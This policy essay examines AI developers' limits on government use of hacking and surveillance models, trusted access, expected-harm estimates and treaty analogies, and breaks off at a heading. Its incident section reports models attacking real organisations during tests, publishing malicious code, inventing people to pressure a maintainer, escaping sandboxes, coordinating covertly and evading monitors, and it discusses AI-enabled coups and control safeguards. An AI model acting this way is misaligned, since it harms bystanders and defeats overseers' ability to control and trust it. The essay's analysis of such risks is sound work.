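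Concern about reliability fits that ban better. Amodei told Michael that Claude couldn't currently conduct fully autonomous warfare reliably, given how grave a mistake could be. Officers can examine an exploit before they use it, and if a break-in fails, the agency usually loses time or secrecy. A weapon that misidentifies a target may kill someone before anybody notices, though a cyberattack can also kill if it spreads to a hospital. Amodei also gave reliability as a reason against surveillance, warning that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

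Money doesn't explain the refusals. Judge Lin records Anthropic's estimate that the government's measures, if left in force, would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence-related clients, and several billion dollars in 2026. The government pointed to Anthropic's revenue growth between April and June, but Lin gave this little weight because an injunction had suspended the measures by then. Refusing may have won Anthropic some goodwill among employees and other customers. Commercial interest better explains Anthropic's concessions, which included giving up most of its earlier restrictions.

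The evidence therefore suggests that Anthropic banned surveillance uses to protect Americans, and weapons uses because its models were not reliable enough. Amodei gave these reasons in private emails as well as in public, which makes it less likely that Anthropic invented them for publicity. Anthropic also told the court that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", so reliability was not its only concern. If reliability was its main concern about weapons, Anthropic should become willing to lift that ban as its models improve. Better models would not remove its objection to surveillance, and might strengthen it.

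### What does a refusal achieve if the customer can switch?

The Pentagon replaced Anthropic in about seven months. By September, it had moved 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*), and the rest was due to move by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The department had given itself 180 days from 5 March, so if it met the October date, it finished only slightly late.

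Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* reports that US Cyber Command is building systems that let its operators switch between AI models, whatever the vendor or country of origin. Brigadier General Reid Novotny, the command's chief AI officer, said this was "just in case our operators want an open-source made-in-China model". The command had its first dedicated AI budget in 2026, and Novotny's job covers both attack and defence. With such a system, an operator whose model refused to write an exploit could send the same request to another model, and if that model were open-weight, there would be no vendor who could object.

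This plan fits poorly with the government's argument to the California court that Anthropic might secretly alter a model before delivering it. A Chinese developer could do the same before publishing its weights, and would have a stronger motive. Cyber Command could reduce the risk by testing the model and running it on an isolated network, but the Pentagon could take the same precautions with Claude.

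Novotny's remarks also suggest that the military already observes some of the limits vendors want. Cyber Command is testing different levels of human oversight but has ruled out fully autonomous use. Novotny said existing military rules cover the danger to hospitals and schools. At Cyber Command, at least, the disagreement may be more about who writes the rules and who can change them than about whether people should stay in control.

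Defenders of refusal reply that the substitutes may be worse. The NSA is part of the department that expelled Anthropic, but it kept using Mythos, partly because of the agency's older chips. It also reportedly accepted a contract without the phrase "any lawful use". So Anthropic seems to have got better terms where its model was harder to replace.

By that logic, developers have refused the uses where refusal probably matters least. An agency doesn't need the best available model to sort location records, and it can run an older or open one as many times as it likes. Finding new flaws in well-defended software does require a leading model, so refusing that use could delay an agency by months, though only until another developer caught up and agreed to sell.

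There is some evidence that a refusal can also set a norm, even if the customer loses nothing. OpenAI announced bans on the same two subjects, and employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their own names, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. But OpenAI might have written its bans anyway, and the penalties have also set an example. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted the company because they were worried about being associated with it, and trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment. A smaller developer that depended on defence contractors would have more to lose by refusing than Anthropic did.

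## Does a trusted government user remove the danger?

Trusted access depends on predicting that the approved users won't cause severe harm. An intelligence agency could give a developer good reason to believe this, and its access could still be dangerous. The model might do something nobody ordered, someone might steal the agency's tools, or officials might use them against the public.

### When the model exceeds its orders

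In 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI attacked real organisations during authorised cyber tests. One of the testers was a government body.

In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models on simulated networks, where each had to find a protected piece of data. To measure the models' maximum capabilities, AISI gave them internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

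In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm.

AISI had not told the models to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs faulty instructions made it seem that no permitted solution existed. These conditions explain part of the behaviour, but an agent also overstepped in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

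Anthropic found four more cases in its own records. It found the first three by searching 141,006 test runs, as described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and the fourth in August. In each case, the prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public products.

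| Claude model | What it did | Harm found |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target | Took credentials, reached several hundred rows of company data and deleted records |
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package | Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model used one security company's credentials to go further into its systems |
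| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Unauthorised access, until the model concluded that the target was real and stopped |
| An early version of Opus 4.6 | Attacked outside systems after it failed to abort the task | Unauthorised access |

The incident at OpenAI was larger. In May and June, models in training found ways to reach the internet and leave messages for one another, though OpenAI had allowed neither. In July, agents stuck on a very hard hacking test built a new message board, pooled their work and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes (isolated test computers) used the board within a week.

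OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the agents obtained limited private data, many credentials and high-level control of some Hugging Face servers. They also took control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI's customer data was unaffected, but The Decoder reports that the agents compromised credentials on four other platforms. One OpenAI team had noticed the messages and the internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in July didn't know how serious this was. OpenAI linked the break-in to its models on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

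Both developers say their usual safeguards would probably have prevented the harm. Anthropic found that the cyber classifiers on its public model would have blocked its three main incidents. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. Its reasoning monitors, which it had not switched on for these tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

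Those findings are reassuring about public products but much less so about intelligence agencies, because an agency that had the filters loosened for offensive work would work under conditions much like those of the tests. AISI similarly warns that agents in a "privileged-access setting" could cause harm by going beyond what anyone authorised.

### Would clear orders be enough?

In July, Anthropic blamed the incidents mainly on the faulty test setup. By September, it had changed its mind and identified two faults in the models. Claude showed biased reasoning, tending to explain away evidence that it was on the real internet. It was also reckless, meaning it was willing to cause harm to finish a task. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals of their own.

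*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested how much evidence it would take to stop the model. The researchers went back to the moment before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code, edited the summary it used to remember its earlier work, and let it continue in a simulation. After 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, Mythos 5 still attacked every time. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Five of the six other models they tested showed the same gap between answers and actions.

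The researchers then added a section telling the model not to attack, but Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 trials. With so few trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. An order in the main instructions might also work better than one in a summary. But a military commander would consider even a 3% rate of disobedience high.

Anthropic's replays suggest that correcting the model works better early. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that when Anthropic restarted the run from early points, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, but only 13% of the time when the company edited the model's earlier reasoning to note that real people might suffer. Once the attack was well under way, a similar correction stopped the model only 5% of the time. This fits the British result, because Järviniemi and colleagues also intervened late.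 An agency would therefore do better to set firm limits before an operation than to rely on correcting the model halfway through.

The Hugging Face incident also raises the problem of who gives the orders. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because nobody had authorised it. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. In a military operation with many agents, one could similarly mistake another's message for an officer's order.

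There are good reasons to expect fewer such failures in real operations than in these tests. Operators would tell the model that its targets were real and which ones it could attack. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised. Newer models also do better. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But newer models also write more often that they may be in a test, so some of the improvement may disappear in real operations.

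A mistake would also have worse consequences in a real operation. *AI-Cyber Operations*, an August 2026 article in the legal and policy journal Just Security, warns that an agent sent against a foreign target could damage bystanders' systems, interfere with other American operations or provoke a military response. A foreign government that found the intrusion would have little reason to believe the model had acted on its own.

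### When someone steals the capability

The NSA built EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Microsoft Windows, to spy on foreign computers. Former officials told the Washington Post in 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw. The NSA warned the company after learning that someone had taken the tool, and Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue online.

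In May, attackers used it in WannaCry, a program that spread between computers, encrypted their files and demanded payment. WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. England's National Health Service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and the health department later put the cost at £92 million. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

NotPetya followed in June. It began in Ukraine, spread to companies around the world and destroyed data on their computers. Both governments blamed the Russian military. In *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (2018), the journalist Andy Greenberg reports a White House estimate of more than $10 billion in damage. NotPetya also spread using stolen passwords, so EternalBlue accounts for only part of the damage.

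The NSA lost control of a hacking tool, and within weeks of its publication other people were using it against targets the agency would never have chosen, disrupting British hospitals. Vetting the NSA more carefully would not have helped. Microsoft had already released a fix, but many organisations had not installed it.

The theft of a model would be harder to remedy than the theft of an exploit like EternalBlue, which attacked one flaw and stopped working on each computer that received the fix. Someone who stole the weights of a model like Mythos could keep using it to look for new flaws, and no software company could issue a fix for that. The thief could also train away the model's refusals. The theft might go unnoticed, since an exploit found with a stolen model looks like any other.

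However, model weights are harder to steal and use than exploits. An exploit is a small file, while a model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter and needs expensive chips to run. A stolen model also loses much of its value once rivals release something as good, which may take less than a year. But size alone is not much protection against an insider. Prosecutors said that Harold Martin, an NSA contractor arrested in 2016, had taken home as much as 50 terabytes of data, the size of dozens of such models.

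An agency could also lose what the model has produced. If it used a model to build several hundred exploits, a thief could take them all without stealing the model's weights. Each could then be used in attacks, as EternalBlue was, and many would affect software that the agency's own country uses. Theft of the exploits is probably more likely than theft of the weights, because the files are small and operators need ready access to them.

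Unless the developer deletes its own copy of a model, giving one to an agency creates an additional target for theft. The agency's classified network may well protect the model better than the company's data centre does, but even a very well protected second copy adds something to the total chance of theft.

### When the holder abuses it

From 1967 to 1973, the NSA searched intercepted communications, without warrants, for the names of Americans on watch lists. The programme, called Minaret, served officials who believed they were protecting the country, and its lists included opponents of the Vietnam War and civil-rights leaders. The Church Committee, a Senate inquiry into the intelligence agencies, counted about 1,650 Americans on them. An internal history, declassified in fuller form in 2013, showed that the lists also included Martin Luther King, Muhammad Ali and Senator Frank Church,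 who later led the inquiry.

Smaller abuses continued after Congress passed a stricter surveillance law in 1978. In 2013, the NSA's inspector general reported twelve cases of deliberate misuse over the previous decade to Senator Chuck Grassley. One member of the armed forces looked up a former girlfriend's email addresses on the first day of access to the system, and an audit caught it. An employee listened to foreign women's calls for about five years, until one of the women became suspicious. Twelve is a low number for an agency of that size, though it includes only the cases that were detected.

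*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) extends the worry to illegal seizures of power. These have always required the help of many people, including soldiers to hold the streets and officials to carry out orders, any of whom may refuse. If AI systems could do that work, a small group would no longer need their consent.

They describe three ways this could happen. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader. Someone could secretly build a loyalty into systems that the government then adopts widely. Or a few people could get exclusive use of powerful abilities such as hacking, weapons design and strategic planning. The third applies directly to trusted access, because a developer that withholds a model from the public and gives it to one agency makes access more exclusive. This may be the right way to keep the model from criminals,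 but it also leaves fewer people able to match what the agency can do.

Agencies answer to courts, inspectors and legislatures in ways that criminal gangs don't, which is a good reason to treat the two differently. The Church Committee's work led to permanent intelligence committees in Congress and a special court for surveillance warrants. In August 2026, Judge Lin ruled against the Pentagon even though the government argued that national security was at stake. Current models also can't control the streets or run a ministry, so nobody could carry out a coup with a hacking model alone.

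The reply works better against slow abuses than sudden ones. Minaret ran for six years, and the public learned about it only after it ended. Overseers also depend on officials whom a president may be able to remove. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. Overseers need witnesses too. If a hundred analysts had to read the messages of a president's opponents, one of them might tell a senator, but a leak would be much less likely if a model did the reading and three people knew about it.

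A larger version of Minaret seems much more likely in the next few years than a coup. It would need only an official with access, a model that searches well and a lawyer willing to approve it. Anthropic's reported ban on using Mythos with Americans' data addresses this risk, provided that someone outside the operation can check that the ban is followed.

### Which safeguards survive on a classified network?

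Whether anyone can check depends largely on who runs the model. In May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, to make their technology available on classified systems, up to top secret. Developers can keep some control if they run the service themselves, as OpenAI says it does for the Pentagon, but they lose most of it if the agency runs its own copy on a network with no outside connection.

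| Safeguard | If the developer runs the service | If the agency runs an isolated copy |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | The developer trains and adjusts them | They remain in the weights until someone retrains the model |
| Filters | The developer runs them | They work only if the agency installs them and leaves them on |
| Developer monitoring | Possible, as far as the customer and secrecy rules allow | Ends, except for cleared staff on site |
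| Logging | The developer, the agency or both keep records | The agency keeps the records and decides who reads them |
| Updates | The developer can install them quickly | The agency tests and installs each one |
| Withdrawal of access | The developer can cut off the service | The developer can withhold only later versions |

Refusals are the safeguard most likely to remain when a model moves to an agency's own systems, because they are part of the model. But a customer that wants the model for offensive operations will want to change them most. The developer may supply a version that seldom refuses, and an agency with the weights and enough skill could retrain the model on its own, though a contract could forbid this.

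Filters are separate programs, so the agency has to run them alongside the model. It could adapt them to its own work, for example by allowing exploits but still blocking help with biological weapons. But the same officials would operate both the model and the filter, so a dishonest agency could switch the filter off without the developer knowing. In an honest agency, the filter would still be a useful check against careless staff.

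The loss of developer monitoring is the largest gap. An agency could build its own monitors but would have to choose them carefully. Anthropic found that a monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning afterwards would have missed the attack, because the monitor also accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. Anthropic's newer monitors, which run live and can block actions, caught the behaviour reliably.

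An isolated system can still record every prompt, answer and command, and the audit that caught the service member in the NSA's records relied on the same idea. The logs' value depends on who reads them. If the head of the operating unit controls them, they will help find misuse by employees but probably not by the head.

An isolated copy doesn't receive updates unless the agency installs them. This protects an operation from a sudden change by the vendor, which the Pentagon said it feared, but it also leaves old faults unfixed. An agency that stayed with Mythos 5 while it tested Mythos 5.1 would be using the model that did worst in Anthropic's replays.

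A developer can hardly withdraw a model from an isolated government network, as Judge Lin found when the Pentagon claimed that Anthropic might disable Claude. A developer that learned of abuse could end the contract, refuse to supply the next version or go to court, but the government's copy would keep working. Roberto Baldoni, who founded Italy's national cybersecurity agency, points out in an article for CEPA, a Washington think tank, that a company hosting an AI agent may be able to stop it when a government can't. On an isolated network, however, only the government can stop the agent.

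### Could governments fill the gaps?

The question became more urgent in August 2026, when a presidential memorandum ordered a programme to let approved American companies spy on foreign cybercriminals and attack their systems under federal control. The government must approve each operation in writing. The memorandum bars operations likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, but it doesn't exclude AI agents. Just Security proposes eight guardrails in case companies use AI agents. Most of these guardrails would also suit an agency's own operations.

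Two of the proposals apply before a model enters service. The government would test the model on realistic simulated networks. Senior officials would then certify that it was fit for the work, and political leaders would certify that its use was appropriate. They would report each decision to committees in Congress. This is practical, since the NSA already has orders to test hacking models and certification needs little more than signatures. But the test results are difficult to trust. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's Astra out of part of their study because it recognised simulations too often for them to rely on its behaviour.

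Three other safeguards apply while the model is working: live monitoring, a way for operators to restrain or shut down the system, and logs that nobody can alter. OpenAI now uses something similar in its own research. An agency could adopt OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alarms without a new law. Monitoring takes extra computing power, and the NSA was short of modern chips, but an agency that lacks the capacity to monitor all its AI agents could run fewer of them.

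Military officers reasonably object to shutdowns because stopping an agent halfway through an operation might expose it or leave a damaged system behind. Baldoni proposes that governments agree in advance on when a hosting company may act, and limit it to narrow, reversible steps such as suspending the agent or cutting its access. Anything more would need a government decision. Officers would know the rules beforehand, which would also answer the Pentagon's complaint about calling a vendor in the middle of a battle. On an isolated network, the agency's own staff would have to apply the rules.

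Just Security's remaining proposals are to allow AI operations only against groups where the benefit clearly outweighs the risk, to toughen penalties for companies that break the rules, and to require reports to Congress whenever an operation exceeds its limits. Penalties may deter a contractor but not the agency that hired it. Reporting takes little effort, but it helps only if somebody in Congress can understand a technical log. Baldoni similarly argues that governments in general have authority "only on paper" if they lack enough technical skill of their own.

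A technical limit on targets would be the easiest addition. The agency could list the addresses an agent may contact and use separate equipment to block all others, whatever the agent concluded about its situation. This would have stopped Opus 4.7 from reaching the wrong company. It would work less well when an operation has to pass through other people's machines, and it couldn't contain a program that spreads by itself, as NotPetya did. Those operations carry the most risk to bystanders, so a person would need to approve each new target.

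Just Security's list does less to address theft. An agency could limit how quickly data can leave the machines that hold the weights, since it is hard to copy a terabyte slowly without anyone noticing. That wouldn't protect a folder of exploits, which is small enough to copy quickly. It would be better to keep fewer exploits, by requiring the agency to report each flaw by a set date unless a senior official renews the secrecy. The NSA would lose some intelligence, and the five years it kept EternalBlue secret suggest that the loss would be considerable. A deadline of a few weeks is therefore unrealistic, though the agency could manage a review every six months.

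Dividing control would be the most useful safeguard against abuse by the holder. An inspector general's office could keep its own copy of the logs and have the power to suspend the model, while the operating unit kept everything else. Inspectors already have the clearances they would need, and a developer could provide the technical training. A developer could ask for this arrangement in its contract, and Anthropic's old rule on equivalent assurance would have given Anthropic a reason to insist on it. A president could still dismiss the inspector general, but would have to do so publicly.

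## Should a capability's danger depend on who holds it?

An honest, well-supervised agency can still have a hacking model stolen, and the model can still attack the wrong target. But such an agency is much less likely to use the model to shut down a hospital than some of the people who would use it if anyone could download it. How much the holder should matter depends on the relative size of these risks, which a simple formula helps to compare.

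### Expected harm

Over one year, the expected harm from a model is:

n·m·u·D + L + E

There are n holders, and each has a chance m of attempting a harmful use during the year. The model raises an attempt's chance of success by u, its uplift, and a success does damage D. L is the expected harm from leaks, such as theft of the weights or of finished exploits. E is the expected harm from the model's own errors, when it does something nobody ordered.

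Expected harm is an average, so a 1% chance each year of losing $1 billion counts as a loss of $10 million a year, although in 99 years out of 100 nobody loses anything.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) multiplies almost the same factors for hacking: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage it does. In its estimates for nine kinds of cyberattack, AI raised the expected damage in seven, and all four factors contributed. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, so there is no general reason to assume that a skilled agency gains little.

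Safety frameworks don't make this kind of estimate. Murray and colleagues object that frameworks measure capabilities instead of risk, so nobody can tell how much a safeguard reduces the risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer 0% on whether it states in numbers how much risk it would tolerate. Such numbers are hard to estimate, though. When nine security experts made estimates for one type of attack, they disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance of success. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures.

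All the figures in the following example are invented. They compare a public release of a hacking model with access for one agency.

| | Public release | One agency |
|---|---|---|
| Holders (n) | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Chance that each attempts harm (m) | 0.00001 | 0.05 |
| Added chance of success (u) | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| Damage from a success (D) | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Direct harm (n·m·u·D) | $2 billion | $50 million |
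| Leaks (L) | Some further harm | 2% chance of recreating the $2 billion: $40 million |
| Errors (E) | Some further harm | 1% chance of a $1 billion accident: $10 million |
| Total | More than $2 billion | $100 million |

In the public release, one user in 100,000 attempts serious harm, which makes ten attempts a year. The model adds two percentage points to each attempt's chance of success, so on average it causes one extra success every five years.

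The agency is 5,000 times more likely than any one member of the public to misuse the model, because it has many staff and powerful leaders. It also gets more uplift, because its staff are skilled. But there is only one agency, so its total is at most a twentieth of the public's.

The agency might also be able to do much more damage than a criminal, because it can plan for months and combine an intrusion with military force. If each successful attack did ten times the damage, the agency's direct harm would rise to $500 million and its total to $550 million, more than a quarter of the public figure before leaks and errors.

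So who holds a capability changes its risk a great deal but doesn't remove it. If everyone at the agency in the first version were perfectly honest, m would be zero and the direct $50 million would disappear. The other $50 million would remain, because it comes from leaks, like the theft of EternalBlue from the NSA, and errors, like those of the models that attacked real companies during authorised tests. Neither depends on what the agency intends. More careful vetting could therefore remove at most half of the expected harm in this example, and better security and supervision would have to deal with the rest.

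An average also doesn't show how rare or how large the losses are. With the tenfold damage, the agency has a one in 200 chance each year of causing a $100 billion loss. A safety framework exists to prevent catastrophes, so a developer could reasonably give that small chance more weight than the average gives it. The formula covers only harm, but a decision about access should count benefits too. An agency that used the model to fix flaws in hospital software might easily prevent more than $100 million of damage.

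### Reasons to judge by the holder

The most familiar reason to consider who holds a capability is legal authority. Police with a warrant may tap a phone, while a private detective who does so commits a crime, and few people would call the equipment equally dangerous in both hands. Elected lawmakers give an intelligence agency its mandate and budget, having decided that some spying is worth its risks. A developer that treats the agency like a criminal gang ignores that decision.

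But legal authority determines what an agency may do, not what might happen. A warrant doesn't make police equipment harder to steal. In the formula, authority mainly affects m, and only while officials stay within it. It also has little force abroad, since no American statute gives the NSA a right that a Chinese court would recognise. Legal authority is therefore a good reason to give an agency access but a poor reason to relax the security around the weights.

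Accountability is a better reason because it can reduce the expected harm. If courts and inspectors cut the agency's chance of misuse from 5% to 1% a year, the expected direct harm falls from $50 million to $10 million a year. They may also reduce the damage by stopping a misuse early.

But this is an argument for judging holders by how well they are supervised, and governments differ in how much supervision they have. A secret unit whose logs no outsider may read could be less accountable than a private hospital that answers to a regulator and can be sued. An agency that wants credit for its accountability should have to show who reads its logs and who can stop an operation. Even if the developer can't see the logs, it can find out whether someone independent does.

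Officials also argue that rivals will have the capability anyway, so refusing it to one's own agency only weakens one's own side. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes some recent evidence on how soon that might happen, from a British and American assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model with open weights. In July 2026, Kimi K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. In a second test, on 41 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running any code the attacker chooses. The best closed models did so on an average of 20 flaws.

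The assessors ran the closed models with their safeguards off, which makes the comparison more useful here because an agency planning offensive work would want them off too. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that a researcher has already used Kimi K3 to find new flaws in real software. A rival with only open models can therefore attack weak networks today, but in July it would still have been well behind against hardened software. Rival governments may also have better models that they haven't published.

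If rivals do catch up, the agency benefits more from having the capability, but most of the risks stay the same. A Chinese hacking model gives the NSA more to defend against, which makes the NSA's own copy more valuable but no less likely to attack the wrong company. Leaks are a partial exception, because once anyone can download an equally good model, a thief gains almost nothing by stealing one, and L falls towards zero. By then, though, the agency could download one too and would no longer need a special arrangement with a developer.

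### Reasons not to

States can do more damage than anyone else, and some have already misused commercial models. Woodward and Rogoyski recount a 2025 campaign by a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state. The group told Claude it was doing defensive security tests, then left an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work to the model. It targeted about thirty organisations and broke into a few of them.

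Extreme damage can carry a lot of weight in the formula. If misuse by one agency could start a war costing $1 trillion, and the other figures stayed the same, a 2% chance of misuse each year would make that agency as dangerous as the public release in the example.

Defenders of access can reply that states could do this damage already. A country with nuclear weapons and thousands of skilled hackers doesn't need a language model to start a war, so the model's uplift might be close to zero. This argument is strong for the largest powers but weaker for a smaller agency that lacks a particular specialist. By this reasoning, a developer should sometimes worry more about a minor ally than about the NSA, though most vetting probably wouldn't work that way.

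If a government has a 5% chance of attempting misuse each year, the chance of at least one attempt in ten years is about 40%, even if the government stays the same. A new leader could quickly raise the yearly chance, and the developer can't take back a copy of the model on an isolated network.

The best answer to the worry that a government may later become dangerous is that models become outdated. If that happens in five years, the hacking model the government inherits will be well behind the best ones, and the developer can refuse to supply a newer one. Short contracts are therefore more attractive than permanent ones. But the agency will still have its stored exploits, which may work on old computers, and its staff will know how to run AI agents in an attack.

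Another objection is that exceptions spread. If a developer admits one agency, others will ask for the same treatment. Twenty agencies like the one in the example would together produce about $1.9 billion in expected harm:

- Direct misuse would account for $1 billion.
- Errors would account for $200 million.
- The chance that at least one of them leaked the model would be about 33%, adding roughly $670 million.

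Together the agencies come close to the $2 billion of direct harm from public release, although each looks acceptable alone. OpenAI has agreed to approve every verified American government body for Daybreak Blue, which suggests how fast the number of holders can grow, though Blue keeps many of the refusals.

Most of those bodies have little reason to attack anyone, and their access may prevent more harm than it causes. A developer can answer the objection by limiting how many holders get the most dangerous version and by judging each new request by how much it adds to the existing risk. The developer would then have to track the total risk across holders, which no published framework clearly requires.

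The hardest objection is that every state considers itself legitimate. The agency's 5% chance of misuse depends on what counts as harmful. An American official might count only illegal or reckless operations. A Chinese official would probably count every intrusion into a Chinese network and put the chance at 100%, which would raise the agency's total from $100 million to $1.05 billion. A careful Chinese estimate would also lower D, because an ordinary act of espionage does far less than $10 billion of damage. But testing the model cannot settle the disagreement, because it is about whose losses matter.

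Nationality is a particularly bad way to judge whether a user is dangerous, because it measures nothing in the formula. A British hospital, for example, is no more likely than an American one to attack a power grid. The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic judged users only by nationality, covering any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched off its two most advanced models for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning.

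A developer can do better by asking about the agency's conduct, including whether a court can stop it, whether an independent inspector reads its logs, and whether it reports the flaws it finds. These questions have factual answers in any country, so developers in San Francisco and Beijing could apply them to their own governments. The target of an intrusion still wouldn't be persuaded that it was harmless, but the developer could distinguish agencies that someone can restrain from those that only claim good intentions.

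Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose assessing a system's danger separately from who may have it. They rate AI systems on capability, autonomy, field of use and purpose, and the highest rating determines which of three tiers a system belongs in. A declared purpose can raise a system's tier but can't lower it. Defence belongs in the top tier, which is open only to vetted organisations under full logging. An agency with a good record could therefore get a dangerous model, but the model would still be classed as dangerous and subject to the corresponding controls.

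That is the better arrangement, because the risks of theft and error remain even when the holder is trustworthy. It would be hard to apply to secret work. Toh and Jain want the operator of a top-tier system to be able to monitor, patch and revoke it, but a developer can't do this for a copy on an isolated network. They also want regulating bodies to run the tiers. In the United States, the body with the most relevant expertise for hacking models is the NSA, which is also a customer.

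### Four existing rules

Governments have faced similar choices with older technologies. Two treaties, a White House procedure and a Californian law take different approaches.

| Rule | What it turns on | Closest AI capability | Where the analogy fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Purpose, for every member state | Help with biological weapons | A conversation has no quantity to measure |
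| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Which states had nuclear weapons before 1967 | Nuclear weapons design | Model weights are much easier to copy than uranium is to make |
| Vulnerabilities Equities Process | The costs and benefits of reporting each flaw | Flaws that a hacking model finds | Nobody assesses the model itself |
| California's SB 53 | Whether the risk comes from lawful federal activity | Mainly weapons work and unsupervised hacking | Excluding a risk doesn't make it smaller |

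#### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention puts the same ban on all 189 member states, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page from the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA). The central test is purpose. A laboratory may keep a dangerous microbe to develop a vaccine, but only if peaceful or protective work justifies the type and amount.

This is a good model for AI help with biological weapons. No state is approved to hold such weapons, so a developer doesn't have to decide which governments to trust with them. OpenAI already follows a similar rule with GPT-Rosalind, its biology model. The Chemical Weapons Convention has the same kind of purpose test, so the approach also suits chemical weapons.

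A test of purpose is harder to apply to a model than to a laboratory, because a scientist's questions about anthrax often have a peaceful explanation and a five-tonne stockpile does not. Purpose is also easy to hide. The Soviet Union hid a very large weapons programme for years after joining the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. But a developer that can read its users' questions has better evidence of their purpose than the treaty's members have of one another's.

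None of the four rules fits persuasion well, though a purpose test comes closest. A ban on propaganda that endangers civilians could apply to every government, but there is no treaty a developer could simply copy.

#### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the clearest example of judging a capability by who holds it. UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five countries that qualify are the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. They promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, not to help other states build them, and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The other members promise not to acquire the weapons and must accept inspections, which the treaty doesn't require of the five. All members keep the right to peaceful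 nuclear technology.

For nuclear weapons design, the treaty already limits which governments an American developer could help, without requiring a judgement about which government is more trustworthy. OpenAI's model at Los Alamos can support the existing US arsenal without breaching the treaty. If Washington arranged the same help for the weapons programme of an ally without nuclear weapons, it would almost certainly break its promise not to assist such a programme "in any way".

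This unequal rule has lasted surprisingly well. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but nine have them today. The treaty is only part of the reason, since American security guarantees also discouraged several allies from building their own. Of the nine, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The members also struggle to agree on changes. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) reports that the 2026 conference deadlocked over Iran, as the 2015 and 2022 conferences had over other regional issues.

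A similar treaty for hacking models would probably fail sooner. Inspectors can measure plutonium and enriched uranium, but they would have no comparable way to count copies of a model. A cut-off date would also have little effect because open models are improving so quickly. Almost every government already spies on computer networks, so few would agree to give up the best tools permanently while a handful of countries kept them.

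#### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

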